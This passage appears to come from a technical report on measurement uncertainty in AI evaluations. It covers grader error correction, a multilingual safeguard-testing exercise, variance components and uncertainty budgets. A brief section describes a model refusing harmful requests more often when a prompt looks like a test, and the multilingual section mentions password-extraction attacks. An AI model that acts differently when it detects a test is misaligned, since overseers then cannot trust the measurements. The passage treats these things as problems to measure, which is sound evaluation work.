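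Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected FrontierMath set, so the public has to rely on Epoch AI's own reviews for the other 326. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Anyone can inspect the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, but this did not prevent the faults, and it makes contamination more likely.

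As a compromise, the organisers of a reference set could write 550 questions by the same process, publish 50 chosen at random and seal the other 500. If outsiders found mistakes in 2 of the 50, the estimated error rate for the sealed questions would be 4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 14%. An interval that wide gives only a rough warning, so reviewers from competing companies could also examine the sealed questions under a confidentiality agreement, and the organisers could publish each question once they retire it.

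### What a check model can reveal

Besides questions and answers, the organisers can issue a check model and the score that a competent laboratory should obtain with it. Suppose several laboratories have jointly established a score of 78.0% for a model with frozen, published weights, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. If the method sets limits of 76.8% and 79.2%, a laboratory with a sound procedure will fall outside them by chance about one time in twenty. A laboratory that gets 74% should look for a fault before it tests anything else. It may have used the wrong prompt template, an old version of the questions or a different parser, or stored the weights at a lower precision, and it cannot tell which from the score alone.

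The check model can score normally even when some established answers are wrong or the questions have leaked. Errors in the established answers affect its score in the same way everywhere, so the score will still match the issued value. Leakage doesn't affect its score because its weights never change, so it will go on scoring 78% even if every newer model has memorized the questions.

Some faults, such as a wrong token limit, mainly affect check models that reason at length, and faults are harder to detect with a check model that passes nearly every question. It therefore seems sensible to use at least two check models that answer in different styles and have pass rates well below 100%. No organisation appears to have issued a check model with an agreed score for robustness tests.

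### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The grader is part of the measuring system, and a laboratory can calibrate it by comparing its verdicts with human labels. People first label a sample of replies as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the grader's verdicts. The laboratory then calculates the grader's sensitivity (se), the share of acceptable replies it passes, and its specificity (sp), the share of unacceptable replies it fails. Both terms come from diagnostic testing in medicine.

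Let p be the true share of acceptable replies and q the raw pass rate, which is the share that the grader passes. As with the observed attack success rate, correct and mistaken passes add up to the raw rate:

q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p).

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

q = (se + sp − 1) × p + 1 − sp,

and solving for p gives

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1).

Take an invented case in which the grader passes 87.9% of the replies, with se = 0.96 and sp = 0.85. Then

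p = (0.879 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.729 / 0.81 = 90.0%.

The raw pass rate was 2.1 points too low because the grader wrongly failed more replies than it wrongly passed. It failed 4% of the acceptable replies and passed 15% of the unacceptable ones, but there were many more acceptable replies.

The correction is itself uncertain because se and sp are estimated from a limited number of labels. Suppose people labelled 700 answers acceptable and 200 unacceptable. The standard uncertainty of se is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 700), or 0.74 percentage points, and that of sp is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or 2.5 points. The next step is to work out how strongly each affects p.

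| Figure | Standard uncertainty | Effect on p of a change of 1 point | Contribution to the uncertainty of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| se | 0.74 points | p / (se + sp − 1) = 1.11 points | 0.82 points |
| sp | 2.5 points | (1 − p) / (se + sp − 1) = 0.12 points | 0.31 points |

Combining the two contributions gives √(0.82² + 0.31²), or about 0.9 points. Although sp is much less certain than se, it contributes less here because only a tenth of the replies are unacceptable. For a model that fails most of the questions, the laboratory would need more labels for unacceptable replies. The correction also multiplies the uncertainty of q by 1/0.81, or about 1.23. The full uncertainty budget should include both this increased uncertainty and the 0.9 points from se and sp.

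With too few labels, the correction can add more uncertainty than the error it removes. If people had labelled only 70 acceptable and 20 unacceptable answers, it would add a standard uncertainty of about 2.8 points to remove a 2.1-point error. The formula is also unreliable when se + sp is close to 1, because the grader is then hardly better than chance. It can even give impossible results. With the same se and sp as before, a raw pass rate of 97% would give a corrected rate of 101%. Such a small excess could be due to chance, but the error rates may also not apply to the model under test.

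This last possibility is the main weakness of the method. Chouldechova and colleagues showed, using attack success rates, that one grader can have different error rates for different systems. The labelled replies should therefore come from models and questions similar to those in the test. People must also label some replies that the grader passed, or the laboratory will never find the unacceptable ones among them.

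### Labelling a sample of the test itself

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption that error rates stay the same. The laboratory draws a random sample of replies from the test it is running and has people label them. It then adjusts the grader's overall pass rate by the average difference between the people and the grader in that sample:

p = (grader's pass rate on all replies) + (people's pass rate on the sample − grader's pass rate on the sample).

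Suppose the grader passes 87.9% of 5,000 replies. In a random sample of 900, people accept 33 replies that the grader failed and reject 14 that it passed. The net difference is 19 replies, or 2.1% of the sample, so the corrected pass rate is again 90.0%. The standard uncertainty of the adjustment is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 points for a pass rate estimated from the 900 human labels alone.

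The gain is modest because the grader misgrades 5% of the replies in the sample. A more accurate grader would give a larger gain, but if the grader misgraded more than roughly 9%, the laboratory would do better using only the human labels.

The disadvantage is that people have to label new replies for every model. With the earlier formula, the organisers can issue se and sp with the grader, and each laboratory can apply them without new labels. Laboratories might reasonably use the issued figures for routine tests and fresh labels when a result has legal consequences.

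### The multilingual exercise

The most detailed official comparison of a model grader with human graders comes from the international network that published guidance on test practice in July 2026. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The teams wanted to develop a common approach to testing safeguards in several languages and to learn how far they could trust a language model as grader. They used two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), and ten languages.

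The English test had 699 prompts from three existing datasets. Of these, 251 were attacks that tried to make the model ignore its instructions and, for example, reveal a password. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The teams produced over 6,000 translated prompts across the nine other languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages had only part of the set.

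Singapore tested both models in all ten languages. A third language model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the participating institutes reviewed these verdicts in the languages they knew, and their verdict replaced the model's when the two differed. The results come from a single run per language, although the organisers had considered the results of three runs in English and two in Japanese consistent enough.

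Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of replies acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Both models did best at protecting intellectual property and worst at resisting attacks. Surprisingly, both did worse on privacy in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

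The grader's reliability varied considerably between languages.

| Language | Verdicts on which grader and people differed | Observation by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | One model gave 62% of its replies to one dataset in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its replies in English |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | The grader passed a reply that leaked the first letter of a secret name |
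| Farsi | 8.9% | The grader missed refusals that did not come at the start of a reply |
| French | 8.3% | Grader and people agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases but less often on refusals |
| Korean | 6.7% | Attacks succeeded more often than in English |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | The models rarely replied fully in Cantonese |
| English | 5% or less | Most disagreements concerned privacy |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories |
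| Malay | 5% or less | The grader often overlooked invented facts |

The French figures suggest that the percentages in the middle column include disagreements about refusals as well as acceptability. In every language except English, attacks caused the most disagreement wherever the teams tested them. The most common pattern was a reply that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The grader often accepted such replies because of the warning.

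These errors can hide real differences between languages. In the exercise, the automatic results looked fairly similar across languages until people checked them. The reviewers found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025, published under the network's earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes).

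The Japanese team published enough detail to calculate se and sp for 400 replies from each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable according to people | 319 | 370 |
| Of these, passed by the grader | 319 (se = 100%) | 370 (se = 100%) |
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, failed by the grader | 41 (sp = 51%) | 11 (sp = 37%) |
| Raw pass rate | 89.8% | 97.3% |
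| Pass rate according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |

The grader never failed an acceptable reply, but it passed about half of Model 1's unacceptable replies and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. This made both models look safer than they were and reduced the difference between them from 12.8 to 7.5 points. If a laboratory had measured sp on Model 2 and used it to correct Model 1's score, it would have obtained 72.0%, almost 8 points below the human result. The two values of sp may differ by chance, because Model 2 gave only 30 unacceptable replies, but a laboratory with so few examples would face the same problem.

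The Korean results show what paired questions can add. The team counted 127 cases in which an attack succeeded in only one language because the replies really differed. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in 29. If the language made no difference, the split would be close to even, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

Because both models have published weights, the exercise also came close to using check models. Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Vij and colleagues do not appear to report how closely these runs matched Singapore's, which is what a check model is used to measure.

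Translation raised problems for the reference labels too. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying, which changed the test. Another prompt was meant to invite a breach of copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", but the Cantonese reviewers assessed the replies from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired. A reply that supplied the poem might therefore deserve different labels in different countries, so the label for such a question should state which country's law applies.

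### When people disagree

Human labels are the reference for the grader, but they also contain errors. In the Korean part of the exercise, four reviewers often disagreed, and the same reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. For several other languages, including Farsi and Telugu, one person did all the labelling, so nobody could measure the disagreement. If 4% of the labels were wrong, a perfect grader would seem to be wrong 4% of the time, and a laboratory that corrected for this apparent error would make an accurate score worse.

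It helps to find out why reviewers disagree. If one of them overlooked a sentence, a second look will settle the matter. If the instructions are unclear, for example on whether a warning excuses what follows it, the organisers should rewrite them and have reviewers relabel the affected replies. Some disagreements will remain because reasonable people judge borderline replies differently.

The organisers need a rule for these remaining cases, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose five people label each of 1,000 replies. All five accept 850 and reject 50, and the other 100 get three votes to accept and two to reject.

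| Rule | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The majority decides | 95% |
| Each reply counts as the share of people who accept it | 91% |
| A reply passes only if everyone accepts it | 85% |

The gap between these figures is definitional uncertainty, and adding reviewers would not reduce it. The organisers should therefore choose one of the rules in advance and include it in the definition of an acceptable answer. Averaging the votes keeps the most information about disagreement among reviewers, while requiring all of them to accept the reply suits tests in which a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

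The Korean team in the exercise proposed labelling replies with several grades instead of a simple yes or no. The Japanese team sorted replies into three levels by asking whether each was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. It also recommended hiding the model's identity and the grader's verdict from the reviewers, who had been able to see both. Seeing them may have made the reviewers agree with the grader more often, in which case the true se and sp are lower than the Japanese figures suggest.

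## Measuring each source of variation

The specimen method fixes 500 questions, their paraphrases, a prompt, the settings and a grader. The organisers could have made each of these choices differently, which would have changed the score by a little or a lot. A laboratory can measure the effect of each choice by varying it while keeping the rest the same. It expresses the spread of the results as a variance, the square of a standard deviation, because the variances of independent effects add up. The part of the total variance that comes from one source is called a variance component.

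### Choice of questions and repeated trials

The laboratory must first decide what its score estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have contained. The measurand μ is of the generalized kind because it averages over a population of items.

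Suppose a model answers 500 questions four times each. It always passes 400 of them, always fails 50, and has an even chance on the other 50, so its expected score is 85%. Let p be its chance of passing a particular question. The between-question variance σ_b² is the variance of p over the questions, here 0.1025. The within-question variance σ_w² is the average of p(1 − p), here 0.025. With N questions and R replies to each, the standard uncertainty of the score (statisticians call it the standard error) depends on the target:

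| Calculation | Result | Correct for |
|---|---|---|
| √(σ_w² / (N × R)) | 0.35 points | Benchmark accuracy |
| √((σ_b² + σ_w² / R) / N) | 1.5 points | Generalized accuracy |
| √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000), as if all replies were independent | 0.8 points | Neither |

The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √N. It also gives 1.5 points here, which is right for generalized accuracy but about four times too large for benchmark accuracy. Most of that standard deviation comes from the difference between easy and hard questions. If every run uses the same 500 questions, the 50 that the model always fails lower the score by the same amount each time and cause no scatter. They add uncertainty only when the score is used to estimate accuracy on other questions.

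NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual formula gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than a valid method did. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the same data can support the claim that one model did better on this test but not that it is better at such questions in general.

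The third row of the table shows a common mistake with repeated trials, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured its size. The study gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs of each, and used the site's own tests to check the 15,840 programs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Intervals that treated the runs as independent were typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for these 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

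The 99 problems were the most recent ones, not a random sample from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the interval for new problems an idealisation, as such an interval would be for most reference item sets.

Their data also show how little repeats can achieve. Unlimited repeats would remove σ_w² from the uncertainty of generalized accuracy but leave σ_b² untouched, so compared with a single run they can reduce the variance by a factor of at most

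1 + σ_w² / σ_b².

The median over the models was 1.34, which narrows an interval by 14%. For the most erratic model, the gain was 23%. These figures hold for a temperature of 0.3 and for problems that most models either always or never solve. A higher temperature, or more problems of medium difficulty, would make repeats more useful.

A laboratory still needs at least two replies per question, because it cannot estimate σ_w² from one. Beyond that, the best number depends on cost. If a new question with a checked answer costs c_q and one reply costs c_r, Zhou and colleagues calculate the optimum as

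R = √((σ_w² × c_q) / (σ_b² × c_r)).

In their data, σ_w²/σ_b² was about 0.28. At that ratio, if a new question costs as much as 100 replies, the optimum is to ask each question about five times. If it costs less than about 3.5 replies, the laboratory should ask each question once and spend the rest of its budget on new questions.

Earlier work on repeats dealt with the fixed test. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, gave six models questions about compass directions up to 30 times and asked how far the average of the next few runs could lie from the average so far. Their prediction interval is

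mean ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′),

where s is the standard deviation of the run scores, n the number of runs so far, n′ the number of future runs, and t a factor from Student's t-distribution. With s = 0.6 points and five runs each time, t is 2.8 and the two averages should agree to within about 1.1 points. At temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random generator), more than three runs were rarely necessary for an interval no more than one point wide. That is a reassuring result for anyone who wants to repeat the same test, but it gives no information about other questions.

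### The mixed model in AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model for estimating generalized accuracy. Its simplest form has the same equation as the Rasch model. The log-odds (logarithm of the odds) of a pass are θ − b, where θ is the language model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The model is "mixed" because it treats θ as fixed for each language model but b as a random draw from a population, usually a normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* adds a term for each pair of language model and question, which covers cases such as one model having memorised one question.

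The NIST team applied mixed models to 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, and the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data. NIST notes that analysts can check some of these assumptions, and that a failed check may reveal a fault in the benchmark.

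Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties, so organisers who want to split a reference set into equally hard parts should not rely on such labels.

Mixed models also separate the variance between questions from the variance within each question. Language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Compared with the fallacies task, the table task had more variation between questions but more consistent results on any one question. A laboratory with money for more replies would probably do best to add new questions to the table task. Repeating questions would reduce uncertainty more on the fallacies task than on the table task.

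### Why temperature zero does not give identical replies

Replies can differ between runs even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) starts its explanation with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

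A server handles requests from many users together, in batches. The size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums among processors, which changes the order of the additions and can slightly change the results. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so these differences look random. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and two replies to the same prompt then differ from that token on. Many engineers blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which may finish their work in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab found that this hardly matters when a model generates text, because the usual programs add in a fixed order as long as the workload is the same.

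The laboratory asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. When the laboratory used new programs that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new programs were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the group behind SGLang, a program for running language models, has since built on this work.

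Differently worded answers can still get the same score, as in this example, where both birthplaces are correct. The effect on scores should be larger for long chains of reasoning, where a change in one early token can lead to a different answer.

Running a check model deterministically would remove the random scatter from its score, so even a very small shift would be noticeable. Laboratories would have to keep the same hardware and software versions, because changing either can still alter the arithmetic. The score could be inaccurate even without scatter.

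### Provider and hardware

A laboratory can measure the effect of the provider by sending the same questions to the same model through two companies. Blackwell and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of 100 questions, at temperature zero and with the same seed. Over 90 runs, the average was 83.3% through Microsoft's service and 84.0% through OpenAI's. If the provider made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 1.3% of such comparisons (p = 0.013). The difference is small, but a laboratory using only one provider could not detect it, however many runs it made.

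Much larger effects are possible. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which changes in numerical precision, batch size and type of chip shifted results by up to nine points at temperature zero.

### Prompt wording and sampling settings

Researchers can measure the effect of prompts by asking a model the same questions in several wordings or layouts. Reported effects vary widely. Messing cites Sclar and colleagues, who found a range of 76 points from formatting alone, and other work in which small changes, such as reordering the answer options, moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. In his own experiments, rewording prompts without changing their meaning had far smaller effects.

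The choice of variants is probably part of the explanation. Searching for the worst layout will find a larger range of scores than testing five paraphrases. Messing had a language model write his variants, and he regards his figures as a lower bound because people would write more varied prompts. A prompt component is therefore hard to interpret unless the report describes the population of prompts it represents.

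Sampling settings need separate treatment because testers choose them rather than drawing them at random from a population. Messing treats temperature as a fixed choice and reports how sensitive the result is to it. In his experiment on safety verdicts, temperature had almost no effect. Blackwell and colleagues saw a larger effect when they replaced the default settings of GPT-3.5 Turbo with temperature zero and a fixed seed, which raised its score on 5,760 questions from 55% to 59%. Fixing the temperature in the method prevents laboratories from getting different results because they chose different temperatures, but the result then applies only to that temperature.

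### Choice of grader

Messing studied graders with material from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. He took four models' replies to 36 risky prompts and dropped three refusals, which left 141 replies. Three language models then judged whether each reply was safe, using every combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

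The graders found 94% of the replies safe. The largest share of the variance, 44%, came from graders disagreeing about particular replies, which statisticians call an interaction between item and grader. Temperature and the wording of the instructions contributed less than 5% each. The interaction's share depends on which graders take part. In a further analysis, it was 61% with three leading commercial graders and 28% with three open-weight ones. The share also depends on the scale, and is 87% rather than 44% on the log-odds scale of a mixed model.

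Messing's companion experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no grader. Three models answered 200 questions eight times under each combination of five prompts and three temperatures, giving 72,000 replies.

| Component | Share in MMLU | Share in safety verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 49.6% | 22.1% |
| Item × model under test | 20.6% | Does not apply |
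| Item × grader | Does not apply | 44.2% |
| Repeats and unexplained rest | 19.8% | 28.5% |
| Item × prompt wording | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Everything else | 2.5% | 1.2% |

The size of each source of variation also depends on how graders give their verdicts. When they rated the political leaning of single texts on a scale from 1 to 5, differences between texts made up 72% of the variance. When they chose the more conservative of two texts, disagreement between graders, both in general and about particular pairs, made up about half of the variance.

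### Why intervals can get worse as data grow

The table shows shares of the variance of a single reply. In the MMLU experiment, prompt wording and its interaction with the model under test together make up only 2% of that variance, but ignoring them would be a mistake. Averaging over 200 questions divides the item components by 200, while the prompt components stay the same size if the laboratory uses only one prompt.

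The total variance in that experiment was 0.144. The three item components add up to 0.112, so the choice of questions contributes √(0.112 / 200), or 2.4 points, to the standard error of one model's score. Prompts account for only 2% of the variance, about 0.0029, but with a single prompt they contribute √0.0029, or 5.4 points, more than twice as much as the questions. This fits Messing's finding that the usual standard error was on average 57% too small for a test with one prompt.

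If the usual 95% interval ignores the effects of prompt and grader, adding questions makes it less likely to include the true value. Suppose a laboratory's prompt and grader raise a model's score from a true 85% to 88%. With 100 questions, the interval is about ±7 points and still includes 85%. With 10,000 questions, it shrinks to ±0.7 points around 88% and excludes 85%. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% interval included the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000.

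He had set the prompt, temperature and grader components to similar sizes for the simulation, so those percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any particular benchmark. His real data give a more mixed picture:

| Experiment | Coverage of usual 95% interval | Coverage with all components |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93% | 93% |
| Safety verdicts | 80% | 93% |
| Political leaning, scale from 1 to 5 | 49% | 93% |

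Although the MMLU intervals were much too narrow on average, they did well because prompts had little effect on two of the three models. A laboratory would have had to test several prompts to know this.

Messing compared ways to allocate the same number of model replies on MMLU. One was to ask each question three times with one prompt, another was to ask as many different questions as possible once each with one prompt, and his own was to add questions first and then prompts. Once all 200 questions had been used, more replies no longer reduced the error of the single-prompt strategies, while his strategy reached about half their error.

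He also compared the approach with human judgement. Nine raters and 45 combinations of grader, prompt and temperature judged which country 50 texts about state institutions favoured. Individual combinations agreed with the human majority between 66% and 84% of the time, and 76% on average. Averaging over the combinations gave 80%. The combinations also tended to disagree with one another on the texts where they disagreed with the people. They matched the human majority every time on the one-third of the texts with the least variation, but only 55% of the time on the one-third with the most. Organisers could use this variation to decide which replies to send to human reviewers.

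### How developers can exploit unmeasured noise

A developer who tries K configurations and reports only the best gains, on average,

(expected maximum of K standard normal draws) × (standard deviation of the noise).

For ten configurations the first factor is 1.54, so noise of 2 points yields a gain of about 3 points without any improvement in the model. Tuning a prompt on the reporting items produces selection bias in the same way. With the components from the political texts, Messing calculated a gain of 0.26 on the scale from 1 to 5, and most of the exploitable noise came from the choice of grader. Averaging over eight prompts reduced the gain by 12%, over three graders by 30%, and over three graders and five prompts by 46%.

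Messing cites Singh and colleagues, who found that Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies, and published only the best score. For 27 draws the factor is about 2.0, which would mean roughly 30% more inflation than for ten (Messing gives 40%). However, the variants were different models and some may have been better than others, so we cannot use the calculation to determine how much of the winning score was luck.

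When a reference method fixes the prompt and grader, developers can't choose their own, but they can still submit many versions of a model or train one to score well with the known grader. Organisers could limit submissions, publish how many each developer made, and keep some of the prompt rewordings and graders secret.

### Variance components from a crossed design

Testing one source at a time misses interactions, such as a rewording that makes only certain questions harder. A crossed design combines every level of each source with every level of the others. For example, a laboratory could write each of 100 questions in the same four styles (formal, terse, chatty and with two typing errors) and collect three replies to every version, for a total of 1,200 replies.

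Analysis of variance gives a mean square for each source, a measure of spread that combines the source's own component with those below it. Subtracting the part due to the lower components, then dividing by the number of replies in each average (12 per question, 300 per style and 3 per combination), isolates the source's own component. The mean squares here are invented.

| Source | Mean square | Variance component |
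|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.05 | (1.05 − 0.09) / 12 = 0.080 |
| Styles | 0.69 | (0.69 − 0.09) / 300 = 0.002 |
| Question × style | 0.09 | (0.09 − 0.03) / 3 = 0.020 |
| Repeats | 0.03 | 0.030 |

Without repeats, the last two rows could not be separated, because an unusual result for one combination could come from either a real interaction or chance. Stanford AIMS Lab gives this as the reason for including repeats in such a design.

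With Q questions, S styles and R repeats, the variance of the score is

0.080 / Q + 0.002 / S + 0.020 / (Q × S) + 0.030 / (Q × S × R).

The laboratory can now compare designs before paying for them.

| Questions | Styles | Repeats | Replies | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 1,200 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 2,400 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 8 | 3 | 2,400 | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 4 | 3 | 2,400 | 3.1 points |
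| 200 | 6 | 1 | 1,200 | 2.8 points |

Doubling the repeats would double the number of replies but barely reduce the uncertainty. The last design needs no more replies than the original one and is better than all the others, though the laboratory has to find 100 more questions with reliable answers. The same kind of calculation for Messing's safety experiment supported using more graders and items. Doubling the items would have cut the variance by 39%, and using a single grader would have roughly doubled it.

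Which terms count again depends on the target. If the measurand covers only these four styles, the term 0.002 / S disappears and the uncertainty of the first design falls to 3.0 points. In the specimen method, the paraphrases are written separately for each question and have no common style. The effects of chance differences in wording therefore average out over the 500 questions, but the effect of a writer's habit that makes every paraphrase easier does not.

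The variance components are estimated from limited data, so they are uncertain too. Four styles, for example, give only a rough estimate of the variance across all styles. Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats, or 450 replies for one model and one temperature. He compared pilots of this size, run with three graders and three temperatures, with full experiments. The predicted variance was within 6% for one scoring method and 26% too low for the other, but both pilots identified the right source of variation to spend money on.

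### Effects that repetition cannot reveal

A crossed design detects only the effects of what the laboratory varies. If all graders share a bias, averaging over them makes the result more stable but does not remove the bias. In Messing's pilot with pairs of texts, the graders picked the second text about 81% of the time. Thousands of repeats in the same order would have seemed to confirm that they preferred those texts. Swapping the order revealed that they favored the second position, and they still chose the second text 66% of the time after he had balanced the order.

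Test detection is harder to expose. Test prompts often have recognisable features, such as a multiple-choice format, a tidy layout or an implausibly convenient scenario, and a model's behaviour may depend on them. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests when the prompt looks like a test and 90% in ordinary use. With 2,000 separate requests, the laboratory would report 98% with an expanded uncertainty of about 0.6 percentage points, which is 8 points too high for ordinary use. Adding items, rewordings, graders or repeats would not correct the error as long as every prompt still looked like a test.

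The laboratory can look for the effect by varying the suspected cue. It would give the same requests once in the usual test format and once in the style of real conversations, with typical spelling, context and earlier messages, and compare the refusal rates. A clear difference would show that the format matters and roughly how much. A difference near zero is harder to interpret, because the imitation conversations may still differ from real ones. Replies sampled from actual use, where the law and the users allow it, would be a better comparison, but the requests would no longer be the same.

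## Combining the sources into one stated uncertainty

Readers of a laboratory's report need one uncertainty figure, so the laboratory has to combine the effects it has measured for items, rewordings, repeats, grader and serving. Adding the five figures would overstate the uncertainty, because independent errors partly cancel. The GUM sets out a procedure for combining them. Bilson and colleagues note that the GUM was developed for quantities and does not cover models that sort things into classes, but a pass rate is a quantity, so the procedure applies to it. The grader's error rates account for uncertainty about single verdicts.

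### The measurement equation

The laboratory starts by writing down how the result depends on everything that affects it. In JCGM's notation, the measurand Y is a function of input quantities X₁ to X_N:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N).

For μ, the measurand for robustness to ordinary rewording, the equation could be

μ = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1) + d.

Here q is the raw pass rate, se and sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and d is a correction for how the provider serves the model. The best estimate of d may be zero, but d belongs in the equation because its value is uncertain.

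JCGM lists ten possible sources of uncertainty, which can serve as a checklist. They include a sample that does not represent the measurand and reference materials with inexact values. In a benchmark, these would be unsuitable items and wrong established answers. The list also has an incomplete definition of the measurand, which JCGM tells laboratories in a note to include when its effect is large. JCGM warns that leaving out an important source can make sound results look incompatible or lead to wrong decisions about conformity.

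### Type A and Type B evaluation

Each input needs a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation obtains it by statistically analysing repeated observations, for example by estimating the variance components of a crossed design. A Type B evaluation uses other information, such as published data or experience.

Suppose a laboratory has access to only one provider. It judges from published comparisons that how the model is served could shift the score by up to 0.9 points either way, with all values in that range equally likely. The standard deviation of this distribution is half its width divided by √3, so the standard uncertainty is 0.9 / √3, or about 0.5 points.

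In the JCGM's classification, Type A and Type B are methods of evaluating uncertainty, not random and systematic effects, because an effect that is random in one measurement can be systematic in another. For example, the organisers of a test label 900 randomly chosen replies to estimate se and sp, so the estimates contain some random error. Every laboratory that uses those estimates then makes the same small error in every score.

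### Sensitivity, correlation and coverage

The sensitivity coefficient c of an input is the change in the result when that input changes by one unit. In the earlier grader example, the coefficient of the raw pass rate q was 1.23.

If the inputs are independent, the combined standard uncertainty u_c follows from

u_c² = Σ (c_i × u_i)².

If they are correlated, each pair adds a term that contains its correlation coefficient r:

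u_c² = Σ (c_i × u_i)² + 2 Σ c_i × c_j × u_i × u_j × r_ij, with the second sum over all pairs.

The estimates of se and sp may be correlated because they come from the same human labels. Lenient reviewers accept more of the replies that the grader failed, which lowers se. They reject only the plainly bad replies, which the grader is more likely to fail, so sp rises. With a correlation of r = −0.5, the grader's contribution in the earlier example would grow from 0.9 to 1.0 points.

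Correlation can also reduce uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because both usually find the same questions hard. The standard uncertainty of the difference is

√(u_A² + u_B² − 2 × r × u_A × u_B).

If two scores each have a standard uncertainty of 1.8 points, the standard uncertainty of their difference is 2.5 points when their correlation r is 0 and 1.8 points when r is 0.5. The same applies to the drop in one model's score from the original questions to the reworded ones.

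The last step is to multiply u_c by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3, to get the expanded uncertainty. JCGM requires laboratories to state k so that others can recover u_c for their own calculations.

### A worked budget

Suppose a laboratory tests a system with 400 items, rewords each item in the same five styles, and collects three replies to each rewording, for 6,000 replies in total. After correction for the grader's errors, the pass rate is 90.0%. All the figures are invented, and the table gives uncertainties in percentage points.

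| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty of the input | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution | Squared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Type A | 0.97 | 1.23 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 45% |
| Rewordings | Type A | 0.65 | 1.23 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 20% |
| Repeats | Type A | 0.16 | 1.23 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1% |
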